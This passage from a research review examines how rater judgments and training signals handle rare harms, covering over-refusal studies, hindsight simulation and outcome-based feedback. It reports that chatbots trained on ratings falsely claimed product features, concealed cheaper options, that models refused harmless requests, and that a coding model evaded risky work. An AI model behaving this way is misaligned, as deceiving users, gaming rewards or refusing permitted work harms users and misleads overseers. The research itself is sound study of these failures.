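| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With a neutral prompt, both models scored a little lower after training, but all four scores fall in the test's "average" band. Training had a much clearer effect on how far the models followed a request to be bold or careful. We would expect this from training to follow instructions, and it doesn't fit easily with the persistent caution that Ouyang, Yun and Zheng report.

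The most relevant test for rare outcomes is in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, which offers enormous but unlikely prizes. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and it doubles with every extra toss. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average payout (half of $2, a quarter of $4, and so on without end), so the average is infinite, yet people will pay only a few dollars to play.

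Most models also bid modest amounts, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. But when Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, which makes the average payout $21, at least 25 of the 28 models bid in line with that average. About half of the $21 comes from prizes that a player would win less than once in 1,000 games. So most models gave very rare outcomes their full weight when they had the odds and could finish the calculation. Their low bids in the original game therefore seem to come more from a habit of giving reasonable-sounding answers than from a distorted view of small chances.

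Huang and colleagues also compared three Qwen models before and after instruction training. The trained versions bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons, the same in 18 and more in 5. Yet the bids' response to changes in the game, such as more money to spend or a chance to play 100 times, stayed in the same category in 30 of 42 cases. The researchers say their experiments don't identify the cause, which could be the original training text, the instruction training or the companies' safety policies.

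Developers can also make a model cautious on purpose. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) did this with written constitutions that described an attitude to risk, which changed the models' measured attitudes far more than the simpler methods it used for comparison. A model's caution may therefore come from its developer's choices rather than from how raters weighed probabilities.

### Refusals of harmless requests

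Excessive refusal seems a more promising place to look, since a refusal is often meant to prevent an unlikely harm. *OR-Bench* (2024) uses the common definition of over-refusal, which is declining a request that the model could have answered safely and helpfully. One example is refusing a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods to watch out for them. A thief could ask the same question, and a rater who gave that possibility too much weight would reward the refusal. The model would then learn to refuse shop owners.

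But the same refusals can arise without any judgment about odds. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) examined a request for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". The model focused on the alarming words and refused. When the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones that kept the meaning, it wrote the recipe. They describe this as shortcut learning, in which a model reacts to surface features that often went with harmful requests in training. This refusal can't come from overweighting a small risk, because the request carries no real risk.

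Raters may still have helped create the shortcut. Ghafouri and colleagues found that rewording a request can change how harmful the same person rates it, and a reward model trained on such scores would learn to react to wording too. That would be an error in the labels, though not one caused by probability weighting.

The mix of rewards also affects how often a model refuses. A developer who penalizes harmful answers heavily, and refusals of harmless requests hardly at all, should expect refusals however well the raters judge each case. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward for answering a harmless request is the average of two scores, one from a reward model that favors helpful answers and one from an AI judge that looks for refusals. Changing the balance between these scores could reduce refusals without changing how likely anyone thinks harm is.

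To attribute a model's behavior to how raters weigh rare outcomes, a researcher would need to know how often a type of request leads to harm and how likely the raters thought that harm was. None of this research on refusals or risk attitudes measured both.

### Can choices separate values from weights?

A more basic objection is that no algorithm could make this correction from labels alone. A rater who rates a harm as 50 units bad and treats a 1% chance as 4% picks the same answers as one who rates it as 200 units bad and treats 1% as 1%, so the labels don't show whether a rater has misweighed the probability or cares more about the harm. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, an algorithm can't learn both a person's values and how the person turns them into choices.

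Varying the odds helps distinguish the two raters. The rater who follows the curve treats a 50% chance of the harm as a loss of about 23 units, while the rater who cares more about the harm treats it as a loss of 100. If both can give up 60 units to avoid the risk, only the second will do so. Tung and colleagues' algorithm relies on such differences, but it still has to assume that distortions follow a certain type of curve and that a harm is equally bad whatever its probability. Neither assumption is certain. Some people find it unpleasant to live with even a small risk of cancer, and part of the extra weight they give that risk may reflect a value that a developer should respect.

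Laidlaw and Russell (2021) are more optimistic. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, they show that uncertain decisions reveal more about people's values than clear ones do. Everyone would release a traveler who certainly doesn't have a dangerous disease, so that decision doesn't reveal how a person balances freedom against public health. People disagree about a traveler with some symptoms and no test result, and how likely the disease must be before someone would impose quarantine reveals the balance they strike. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an algorithm can recover this balance exactly, even for some people who ignore part of the evidence.

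Their proof doesn't cover people who misweigh probabilities. Suppose two doctors treat patients for a heart attack whenever the chance of one is at least 10%. The first doctor weighs that chance correctly, so she must consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The second acts as if 10% were 17%, so he must consider it only about five times as bad. Both treat the same patients, so the algorithm would return nine for each of them.

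Laidlaw and Russell also cite the description-experience gap as a reason to distrust methods that ask people to judge comparisons in the abstract. They would rather observe real decisions. But experience shapes an emergency doctor's decisions, so observation could replace one distortion with another.

Developers can also collect more than choices. Aydogan and Gao separated values from weights by first measuring how each student valued money. A developer could ask raters how bad a harm would be and how likely they think it is, as well as which answer they prefer. If the first two answers are accurate, the developer could then spot a rater who puts the chance of harm at 1% but chooses as if it were 4%. But people can misjudge both how bad a harm is and how often it happens.

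## Does showing raters simulated consequences improve their labels?

Raters who see a simulated consequence of an AI's answer can spot bad advice they would otherwise rate highly. The best evidence comes from imaginary purchases, where bad advice usually led to a bad result. Nobody seems to have tested the method on rare harms. Its simplest form, which shows one simulated result per answer, would probably teach a model to ignore them.

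### False hopes and two ways to value a conversation

A person who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice affects that prediction. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a cheap television has everything they want, the shopper expects to be pleased and rates the chatbot highly. Training then rewards the claim, whether or not it is true. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Kaiqu Liang and four colleagues at Princeton University proposed removing that reward by simulating what happens after the advice and then asking for the rating.

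Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. The foresight value is the benefit the user expects, going by what they believe once the conversation is over. The hindsight value is the benefit to expect according to a world model, a separate model that simulates what happens next:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Each s is a way the world might be, such as "this television has 8K resolution", and Σ means adding up over all of them. U(s) is how well the user would do if s were true, given what they decide to do. The formulas differ only in their probabilities. One uses b(s), which is how likely the user thinks s is, and the other uses w(s), which is how likely s is according to the world model.

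Suppose, with invented figures, that a shopper insists on 8K and the shop has only one television that might have it. The world model assigns a 10% chance that it does. Buying a television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot honestly says the television probably lacks 8K, the shopper leaves. If it dishonestly promises 8K, the shopper becomes 95% sure and buys the television. Using the shopper's 95%, the dishonest conversation has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which is higher than the honest one's 0. Using the world model's 10%, its hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is lower than the honest one's 0.

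The promise raised b(s) from 10% to 95% but did not change w(s), because the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The chatbot's words can still affect what the shopper does, which is the effect a developer wants to judge.

Liang's team point out that the world model can be inaccurate without bringing back the incentive to raise false hopes, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. But an inaccurate world model can still lead training to reward bad advice. If it put the chance that the television had 8K at 90% when the true figure was 10%, training would favor the chatbot that sold the television.

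They also prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. The unseen part can change the difference between two outcomes by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ sets how much later rewards count, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in one step. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 at N = 0 and about 0.05 after 50 steps, so a long enough simulation catches consequences that arrive late. But if the worst reward is −10,000, the limit after 50 steps is still about 460. A longer simulation also doesn't make a 1-in-1,000 harm much more likely to turn up if the danger is either present from the start or absent throughout.

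### Televisions, restaurants and courses

To test the idea, Liang's team built an imaginary online marketplace. Each training label came about like this:

1. Advice. A simulated customer with one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the chatbots of two shops. The chatbots can see the product records, and the customer can't.
2. Choice. In each shop, the customer picks one of three products or buys nothing.
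3. Result. The world model reveals what happened. In the version called partial hindsight, the customer gets only limited information, such as whether the product they bought meets the requirement.
4. Label. A judge picks the shop with the better service, and training uses that choice in the ordinary way.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, played the customer, the world model and the judge, so no person supplied a training label. The chatbots being trained were two smaller Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,200 scenarios for testing.

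The products came in ten categories, with eight features each, and the records listed every feature as present, absent or unspecified. Two other tasks had the same structure. In one, the customer wanted a restaurant with, for example, a particular style of pizza, and in the other an online course with a particular kind of certificate.

The researchers measured how well customers did with a score they call true utility. A customer scores −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,807 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,475 scores 0.82.

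When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings using a reward model, customers were almost perfectly satisfied at the end of the conversation, but their true utility was −0.71. With partial hindsight, it was 0.18. A method without a reward model gave −0.51 with immediate ratings and 0.18 with partial hindsight. The restaurant and course tasks, which used Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. The improvement is large, though 0.18 is not much better than a customer would do by buying nothing.

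Even a weak world model helped, as true utility was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice. Some of the honesty carried over to other subjects. On one set of questions about spotting invented facts, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after ordinary training in the marketplace and rose to 58% after hindsight training.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang's team then had 200 people use the trained chatbots, 100 for each kind of training. Each person had a shopping task with a requirement and asked a version of Llama-3-8B about features and prices. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to return the product, which was the measure of regret.

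| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots looked equally good in the first ratings, which people gave before seeing a consequence of the advice. The chatbots' second ratings, given afterward, differed by more than a full point, in the same direction as the true utility. This before-and-after comparison of the same people's judgments of the same advice is the best available evidence that seeing a consequence makes people's labels more accurate. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating didn't correlate reliably with how well they did.

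It is less clear that simulation caused the improvement. Buyers learned a fact from the result that was already in the product record, so a rater with the record could have caught the false claim without any simulation. The experiments didn't include a group of raters who saw the record but no simulation. Fact-checking may be enough for advice about televisions, but advice about a headache is different because no record lists how a particular user will feel next week.

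The study also tested how people rate finished chatbots, not what happens when chatbots are trained on people's labels. To justify the AI judge, Liang's team had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the AI judge every time. Ten matches are not conclusive, because a judge that agreed with the majority in only 74% of all scenarios would still match it in all ten about one time in 20. These people apparently chose after talking to the chatbots but before learning any results, so the check applies more to immediate ratings than to hindsight ones.

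In one failure, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, so the customer bought it, and it met the requirement. With partial hindsight, the customer learned about the machine they bought but not the cheaper one, so nothing looked wrong. Liang's team acknowledge that such training may still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. In their tests, satisfaction closely matched true utility when hindsight revealed everything, but a developer can reveal everything only in a setting as small as this shop.

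Above all, bad outcomes were common. Nearly two-thirds of the purchases in the left-hand column of the table ended in regret, so a single simulated result would usually reveal bad advice.

### Follow-up research

In a later paper, *Machine Bullshit*, the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Llama-3-8B told shoppers that a product had the feature they wanted. When the record had no information about the feature, the model claimed it was there 20.9% of the time before ordinary training and 84.5% afterwards. When the record showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

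Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers on a multiple-choice question. They concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than lost track of it. If that's right, a rater who sees only the conversation has less and less evidence of a product's quality as training proceeds, because the model sounds equally positive about good and bad products.

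No other team appears to have published a test of hindsight simulation with human raters. In 2026 several groups used hindsight for AI agents, but with observed rather than predicted consequences, and no human raters. In *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, an agent in a simulated household takes an apple from a cabinet, and a model then scores that step again with the result in view. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) has a teacher model reassess an agent's action using the feedback that followed, and trains the agent toward the teacher's judgment.

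Other research tries to make the simulated people more realistic. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) starts with a written description of a real user. Several AI models act out that user, and a judge identifies where they differ from the real conversation. The description is then revised and the process repeats. Hindsight simulation needs something like this, because a simulated patient who always sees a doctor in time would make any medical advice look safe. But the comparison can correct only behavior that appears in a real conversation, and there may be no conversation from a patient who ignored a warning and died.

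### Doctors, investors and the vaccine-hesitant

Psychologists were showing people simulated outcomes years before anyone tried it in AI training. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, gave people seven well-known probability puzzles, with and without a simulator that produced outcomes one after another. One was the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize, and the player may switch. Switching wins about two-thirds of the time, though most people think it makes no difference. Anyone who plays a few dozen simulated rounds can see the advantage. After using the simulator, even people who knew little statistics gave accurate answers.

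Experts need such help too. In *Using simulated experience to make sense of big data*, Hogarth and Soyer (2015) argue from an experiment with 257 economics scholars that written statistics can mislead even very knowledgeable people.

The puzzles are hard because people combine probabilities badly. A simulator combines them correctly, but it doesn't make a small sample reliable. In an article on forecasts, Hogarth and Soyer (2015) base their case for simulation on people's skill at judging frequencies when feedback is plentiful and unbiased. For a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000, plentiful feedback means thousands of cases. Hogarth and Soyer call experience "kind" when it is valid and "wicked" when it misleads, and they recommend a clear description over wicked experience.

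Simulated experience can also lead people to take more risk. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) had people divide money between a risky fund and a safe one. Some read the figures, some saw a graph, some sampled possible returns, and some used a "risk tool" that combined all three. People who sampled returns, either on their own or as part of the risk tool, put more into the risky fund and thought a loss less likely.

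That may well have been an improvement, if the others were exaggerating the danger. In a later experiment, investors who started from a description took several rounds to settle on about the same share of risky assets as those who had started with a simulation. So people may have learned early from the simulation what they would have learned from real experience. However, a short run of simulated returns can easily include an ordinary bad year but is unlikely to include a once-in-a-century crash, and people who see too few returns to encounter such a crash would also become bolder.

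The effect on doctors went in the opposite direction. In *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats*, Wegwarth, Spies and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 300 general practitioners and 300 pain specialists in Germany to one of two formats for learning about strong opioids for long-term pain not caused by cancer. Half saw a fact box, a table of benefits and harms per 100 patients. The other half saw the same information as an interactive simulation of benefits and harms developing over 12 months of treatment.

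Both formats improved doctors' knowledge of the numbers by about the same amount, though many still got them wrong. For the risk of misuse or addiction, the share of general practitioners who gave a roughly correct figure rose by 22 or 23 points in each group, to 45% with the fact box and 47% with the simulation. Yet nine months later, the doctors who had seen the simulation reported a larger change in what they prescribed:

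| Change in patients per 100 who received the drug | Fact box | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opioids, general practitioners | −2.2 | −3.9 |
| Weak opioids, general practitioners | +1.4 | −3.8 |
| Strong opioids, pain specialists | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Weak opioids, pain specialists | +0.6 | −2.3 |

The two groups ended up with about equally accurate estimates of the odds, yet the simulation changed prescribing more. If raters respond in the same way, asking them how likely a harm is might not reveal how far a simulation had shifted their labels. The effects are small, though, and rest on doctors' own reports. Nearly three in ten doctors had dropped out by the follow-up, when the rest saw their earlier intentions on screen and only had to adjust them. Wegwarth and colleagues also note that fewer than 5% of the doctors ran the simulation more than once or used its filters. A rater with hundreds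 of answers to label would presumably explore even less.

The most relevant trial for rare outcomes is *Vaccination Intention Following Receipt of Vaccine Information Through Interactive Simulation vs Text* (Wegwarth, Mansmann and colleagues, 2023). The participants were 1,255 German adults, recruited in 2022, who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine and were undecided about it. Participants were told how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people per 100,000 in their age group would catch the disease, go to hospital or die, and how many would suffer side effects such as heart inflammation. Again, half read text and half used a simulation with the same content.

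With the simulation, 32.6% of people came to a more favorable view of the vaccine's benefits and harms, compared with 18.0% with text. The effect on intentions was smaller. With the simulation, 19.5% became more inclined to get vaccinated, compared with 15.3% with text. In both groups, around one person in ten became less inclined.

So simulation can affect how people weigh rare outcomes against each other, at least when the designer has included every outcome at the correct rate. But despite random assignment, 55.0% of the simulation group began by thinking the harms outweighed the benefits, against 47.8% of the text group, so the simulation group had more room to shift toward a favorable view. The researchers adjusted for this, and argue that the simulation group's greater distrust of the government would, if anything, have hidden part of the effect. They didn't check whether anyone got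 vaccinated.

When a simulation changes a rater's label, the change alone isn't evidence that the label has improved, because vivid experience can be more persuasive whatever its message. In *Virtual reality reduces COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy in the wild*, people who played a virtual-reality game about community immunity raised their intention to take a hypothetical vaccine by 9.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.3 points for text and images. The designers wanted to show the collective benefit of vaccination. A game about side effects might have lowered people's intention by just as much.

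Raters would also be watching consequences that happen to someone else. They lose nothing when a simulated patient goes to hospital, whereas the laboratory players lost their own points. Hertwig and Wulff list as an open question how far such vicarious experience works like one's own.

### One simulated result per answer

Liang's team describe their method as repeatedly sampling outcomes to maximize the average benefit. This works well when the outcomes are common, even if each rater sees only one. In the television example, suppose raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If they knew that buying the television was worth −0.8 on average, 31% would prefer the dishonest chatbot. If each rater instead saw one simulated purchase, and the television had 8K in a tenth of the simulations, 32% would prefer the dishonest chatbot, a difference too small to have much effect on a reward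 model.

With rare harms it breaks down. In the headache example, the reassuring answer has an average loss of 10 units (a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000), and the answer with the warning signs has an average loss of 1. The second answer should score 9 points higher. Now suppose each rater sees what happened to one simulated user under each answer:

- In 999 comparisons out of 1,000, the headache goes away. The reassuring answer looks better by 1 unit, and 73% of raters pick it.
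- In the remaining comparison, the reassuring answer leads to disaster and practically every rater picks the other one.

The reassuring answer still wins 73% of the labels, and the reward model scores it about 1 point higher. The label is wrong even though the simulator was accurate and the raters judged every case sensibly. A million more comparisons would give the same 73%, because a comparison records which answer did better but barely records by how much, so one disaster can offset only a few slightly more pleasant afternoons. The result is the same as following the rule Blavatskyy saw in the money gambles, which is to take whichever option is more likely to do better this time.

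Hindsight simulation with single cases would therefore recreate the neglect of rare events that comes from small samples, and might be worse than no simulation. A rater who has just watched the patient recover has a reason to stop worrying about a haemorrhage, which a rater with only the text might still consider. No experiment has tested this prediction with raters, but for the labels it follows from the arithmetic.

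### Good advice and bad luck

The opposite mistake is to blame an answer for an outcome nobody could have foreseen. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain from a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Students rated the decision as better when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't matter, but it affected their ratings anyway.

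Judging advice by its result is sometimes reasonable. In the imaginary shop, the buyers were right to mark the chatbot down because the result showed that it had lied about something it knew. But people judging the doctor learn nothing more about his reasoning from the man's death, because they already knew the risk of death was 8%.

For training, though, some blame for bad luck is harmless and even useful. Suppose raters score each bypass operation by the years of life it adds or takes away. If a success adds 5 years, a death takes away 10, and 92% of operations succeed, the average is 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 10 = 3.8 years. Every death counts against the operation, and the average is still correct. Outcome bias does damage when raters see too few cases for luck to even out, or when they overreact to bad outcomes. In this example, overreaction would turn the average negative only if raters treated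 a death as worse than losing 57.5 years of life.

Both problems are worse for rare harms. Even the answer that includes the warning signs will sometimes be followed by a disaster, because some people ignore warnings. If a rater happens to see one such case among 20, the danger will look like 1 in 20, and they may prefer an answer that sends everyone with a headache to hospital. Telling raters to disregard luck probably won't be enough, because Baron and Hershey's students already believed they should, and it still affected their judgments. A developer could instead ask raters to judge the advice before they see the outcome, and then ask whether the outcome revealed anything the AI could have known.

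### Events the simulator leaves out

Everything so far depends on the simulator producing the rare event at the right rate. A language model asked to write what happened to someone with a headache may nearly always write that it went away, since that is the most likely continuation. Or it may produce far too many haemorrhages, because people write about those. Nobody knows which, and it could depend on how the developer words the request.

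The warning signs are worth including as long as the danger is more common than 1 in 10,000. A simulator that produced the danger once in 50,000 cases would lead raters to the wrong answer even if they saw every case and averaged perfectly. If the simulator produced it once in 50 cases, raters would be too cautious, just as they would be if they overweighted the danger.

Liang's finding that a weak world model still helps doesn't settle this, because their simulator had a much easier task. It reported whether a product had a feature, and the possible results were known in advance. The researchers say longer chains of cause and effect will need simulations that adapt to the situation. A headache that turns out to be dangerous involves at least three steps: what the patient notices, whether they act on it, and what the hospital finds.

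The dishwasher example is a warning here too. Training led the model to conceal the one thing that the simulated customer never learned. If a simulator leaves out rare side effects, a model won't be penalized for not mentioning them, and will probably be rated slightly higher for sounding more pleasant.

A developer can add the rare event by hand, looking up how often it happens and making the simulator produce it at that rate. This works only for dangers somebody has thought of. The rater also may not need a simulation, since the developer could just state the rate.

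### Many cases at once, or cases with odds

If each rater saw a large enough batch of simulated users, most labels would favor the right answer. A batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one dangerous case, and one is enough to outweigh the worry the warning signs cause the other users. The batch needs at least 693 users, because a smaller one is more likely than not to contain no dangerous case. For a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 users, the batch would need about 69,000.

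Nobody can read that many case histories, so the developer has to condense them into a grid of colored dots or a count, which is more like a description than an experience. In the gambling experiments, the Nottingham participants had a complete record of the cards and still overweighted rare outcomes, while Aydogan and Gao's students, who drew every ball one at a time, gave a rare large prize about the right weight. A grid might therefore make raters exaggerate a rare harm. Going through every case one at a time might avoid this, but it isn't practical.

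The other option is to state the odds and also show a few cases. Since experience tends to override a description, a rater who watches 20 patients recover may discount the stated 1 in 1,000 risk, even after reading it first. Explaining that 20 recoveries are what the odds predict would presumably help. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley's risk tool combined description and experience, but their investors faced ordinary losses, not rare disasters. *Providing information for decision making*, a review by Hogarth and Soyer, compares description, simulation and mixtures of the two, and lists gaps in what researchers know about communicating probabilities.

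A developer who knows the odds could also apply them directly instead of asking raters to weigh them. The rater would see two simulated users for each answer, one whose headache goes away and one who is in danger, and score how bad each result is. The developer would multiply the scores by 0.999 and 0.001 and add them up. If the scores are accurate, the reassuring answer gets a loss of 10 and the one with the warning signs gets a loss of 1. This takes four cases instead of thousands. The rater no longer has to judge how likely the danger is, and a lucky or unlucky draw can't affect the label. But the label then depends on the published rate and on the rater's sense of how much worse a haemorrhage is than a worried evening. A scale from 1 to 5 can't express a difference of 10,000 to 1, and people who have only read about an illness are often wrong about how bad it is.

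## Can feedback from real outcomes replace raters' predictions?

Real outcomes can replace raters' predictions when the outcomes arrive quickly and someone records them, as when a program fails or a forecast turns out wrong. Nobody has yet made this work for rare harms from advice, and collecting more outcomes won't be enough. Most signals in use record which result was better or whether a user seemed satisfied, and a rare disaster hardly changes either. A developer would also have to record how bad each outcome was and hear from the people who had the worst outcomes.

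Outcome-based feedback here means a training signal taken from what happened after someone used an output. In research on mathematics, "outcome-based" usually describes training that scores only a model's final answer and ignores the working. That answer is checked against an answer key, so nothing needs to happen in the world. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) connects the two meanings by applying training methods developed for exact answers and code tests to forecasts of world events.

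### Code tests

Feedback from real outcomes is easiest to get for code, because a computer can run it and check the result at once. But a test catches only the kinds of failure its author looked for. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six AI coding agents 450 tasks built from 150 real security flaws. The instructions described what the software should do but didn't mention security. One hidden set of tests checked whether the code worked, and another attacked the running program. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and withstood the attack.

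A program that imports documents, for example, can handle every ordinary archive correctly and still let a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder. Users would have no complaints until somebody attacked it. Wu and colleagues tested finished agents and did not train them, but a developer who rewarded code whenever it worked would have rewarded vulnerable code on about half or more of the tasks.

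The security tests measure a harm that is rare in ordinary use by causing it on purpose. Researchers can't do that with a harm like a brain haemorrhage. The tests show whether an attack would succeed, but not how often anyone would try it or how much damage it would do. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) points out that a failed security test proves that a flaw exists, but a pass doesn't prove the code is secure, because testers can't try every malicious input.

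### Forecasts

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events in the news. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability, p, that the event would happen. A separate AI model looked up what happened over the following days or weeks. The forecast then earned this score:

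score = ln(p) if the event happened, or ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Training improved the model's Brier score by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179, on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. The trained model also beat an untrained one seven times its size.

This way of scoring can, in principle, handle rare events. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a forecaster who says 1 in 1,000 scores −0.0079 on average. Saying 1 in 100 scores −0.0146, and saying 1 in 10,000 scores −0.0093. The accurate forecast gets the highest average score, even though any single event either happens or doesn't.

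The choice of score matters a lot when training on real outcomes. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used a Brier score as the reward when they trained an agent on more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The agent's calibration (how well its probabilities matched the actual frequencies) improved by 30% to 40%. But under a Brier score, a 0% forecast for a 1 in 1,000 event scores on average only one millionth of a point worse than the correct forecast of 0.1%, so training does almost nothing to teach the difference. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. For a 1 in 1,000 harm, a 0% forecast would get a perfect score 999 times out of 1,000.

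Turtel and colleagues don't report separate results for rare events. Their model couldn't give a probability below 0.1%, and their calibration test sorted forecasts into ten bands. If the bands were equally wide, forecasts of 0.1% and 9% would be in the same band.

Advice is harder to score than a forecast, such as a predicted election result, because advice can change the outcome. A patient's recovery may well depend on what a chatbot recommended, and nobody learns how the same patient would have done with different advice.

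### Kept edits, hearts and later ratings

Companies can also watch what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a test on users, the number of edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Neither figure measures rare harms, and an edit with a security hole would count as a success for as long as it stayed in the code.

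Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because training penalized bad code but not a failure to write code. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A medical chatbot trained only on bad outcomes might similarly learn to say as little as possible.

Meta trained a model on an even simpler signal, the heart emoji that users can add to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. When hearts counted heavily in training, users gave 28% more hearts, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also fell. The model also began to say goodbye at odd moments, because people often send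 a heart at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues considered training on whether users came back, but warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model.

Measures of use can also miss the people who matter most. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) judges new versions of chatbots by how many users engage with them and how much those users engage. A person who left after being harmed would lower the first number exactly as much as a person who left out of boredom, and wouldn't be counted in the second.

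Ratings collected after people have acted on advice come closest to what a developer would want. Luettgau and colleagues asked people about the advice two to three weeks after they received it, but for research rather than to train a model. For ethical reasons, they studied a single structured conversation instead of the heavy or crisis use that causes the most concern. The seven-week nutrition trial by Li and colleagues had 81 participants, so it had about an 8% chance of including even one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 1,000.

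### One disaster in a hundred

Suppose a developer could solve all these problems and learn exactly how every piece of advice turned out. Suppose also that risky advice turns out 1 unit better than safe advice in 99% of cases and 200 units worse in the other 1%. On average, the risky advice is then 1.01 units worse (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01).

If the developer marks which advice turned out better in each case, 99% of the labels favor the risky advice. The Bradley-Terry model then scores it ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6 points, higher. This ranking is wrong even though every label is correct. The gap would be the same if the harm were 200 million units instead of 200. If the harm occurred in only 1 in 1,000 cases, the risky advice would lead by 6.9 points. Labels based on simulated consequences shown one at a time have the same fault, and using real consequences doesn't fix it.

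A five-point satisfaction scale also fails to rank safe advice above risky advice. If risky advice ends in disaster 1% of the time, and users rate it 1 when it does and 5 when it doesn't, its average is 4.96. That is higher than the average for safe advice that always gets a 4. The safe advice would average higher only if each harmed user gave a rating below −95.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this result. When something that affects people's judgments is hidden from the reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, not by their average value. In the headache case, the hidden fact is which user is in danger. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of these customers would rather not read about a grant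 for low-income students, so training removes any mention of it. The students who needed the grant lose much more than the majority gains.

They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from wins and losses alone, even with unlimited comparisons. Fitting a model to numerical scores can do this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that the Bradley-Terry model could recover the strength of a preference if one person compared the same answers many times and chose as the formula assumes. But a 99% majority that arises because most people happened to avoid a harm shows only that the harm is rare.

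Training on comparisons can make an initially accurate model less accurate. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past a fragile object. Its estimates of the danger were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. A judge who knew the real result then truthfully said which of two described outcomes was closer to it. Bradley-Terry training on these answers moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given situation, and more comparisons didn't help.

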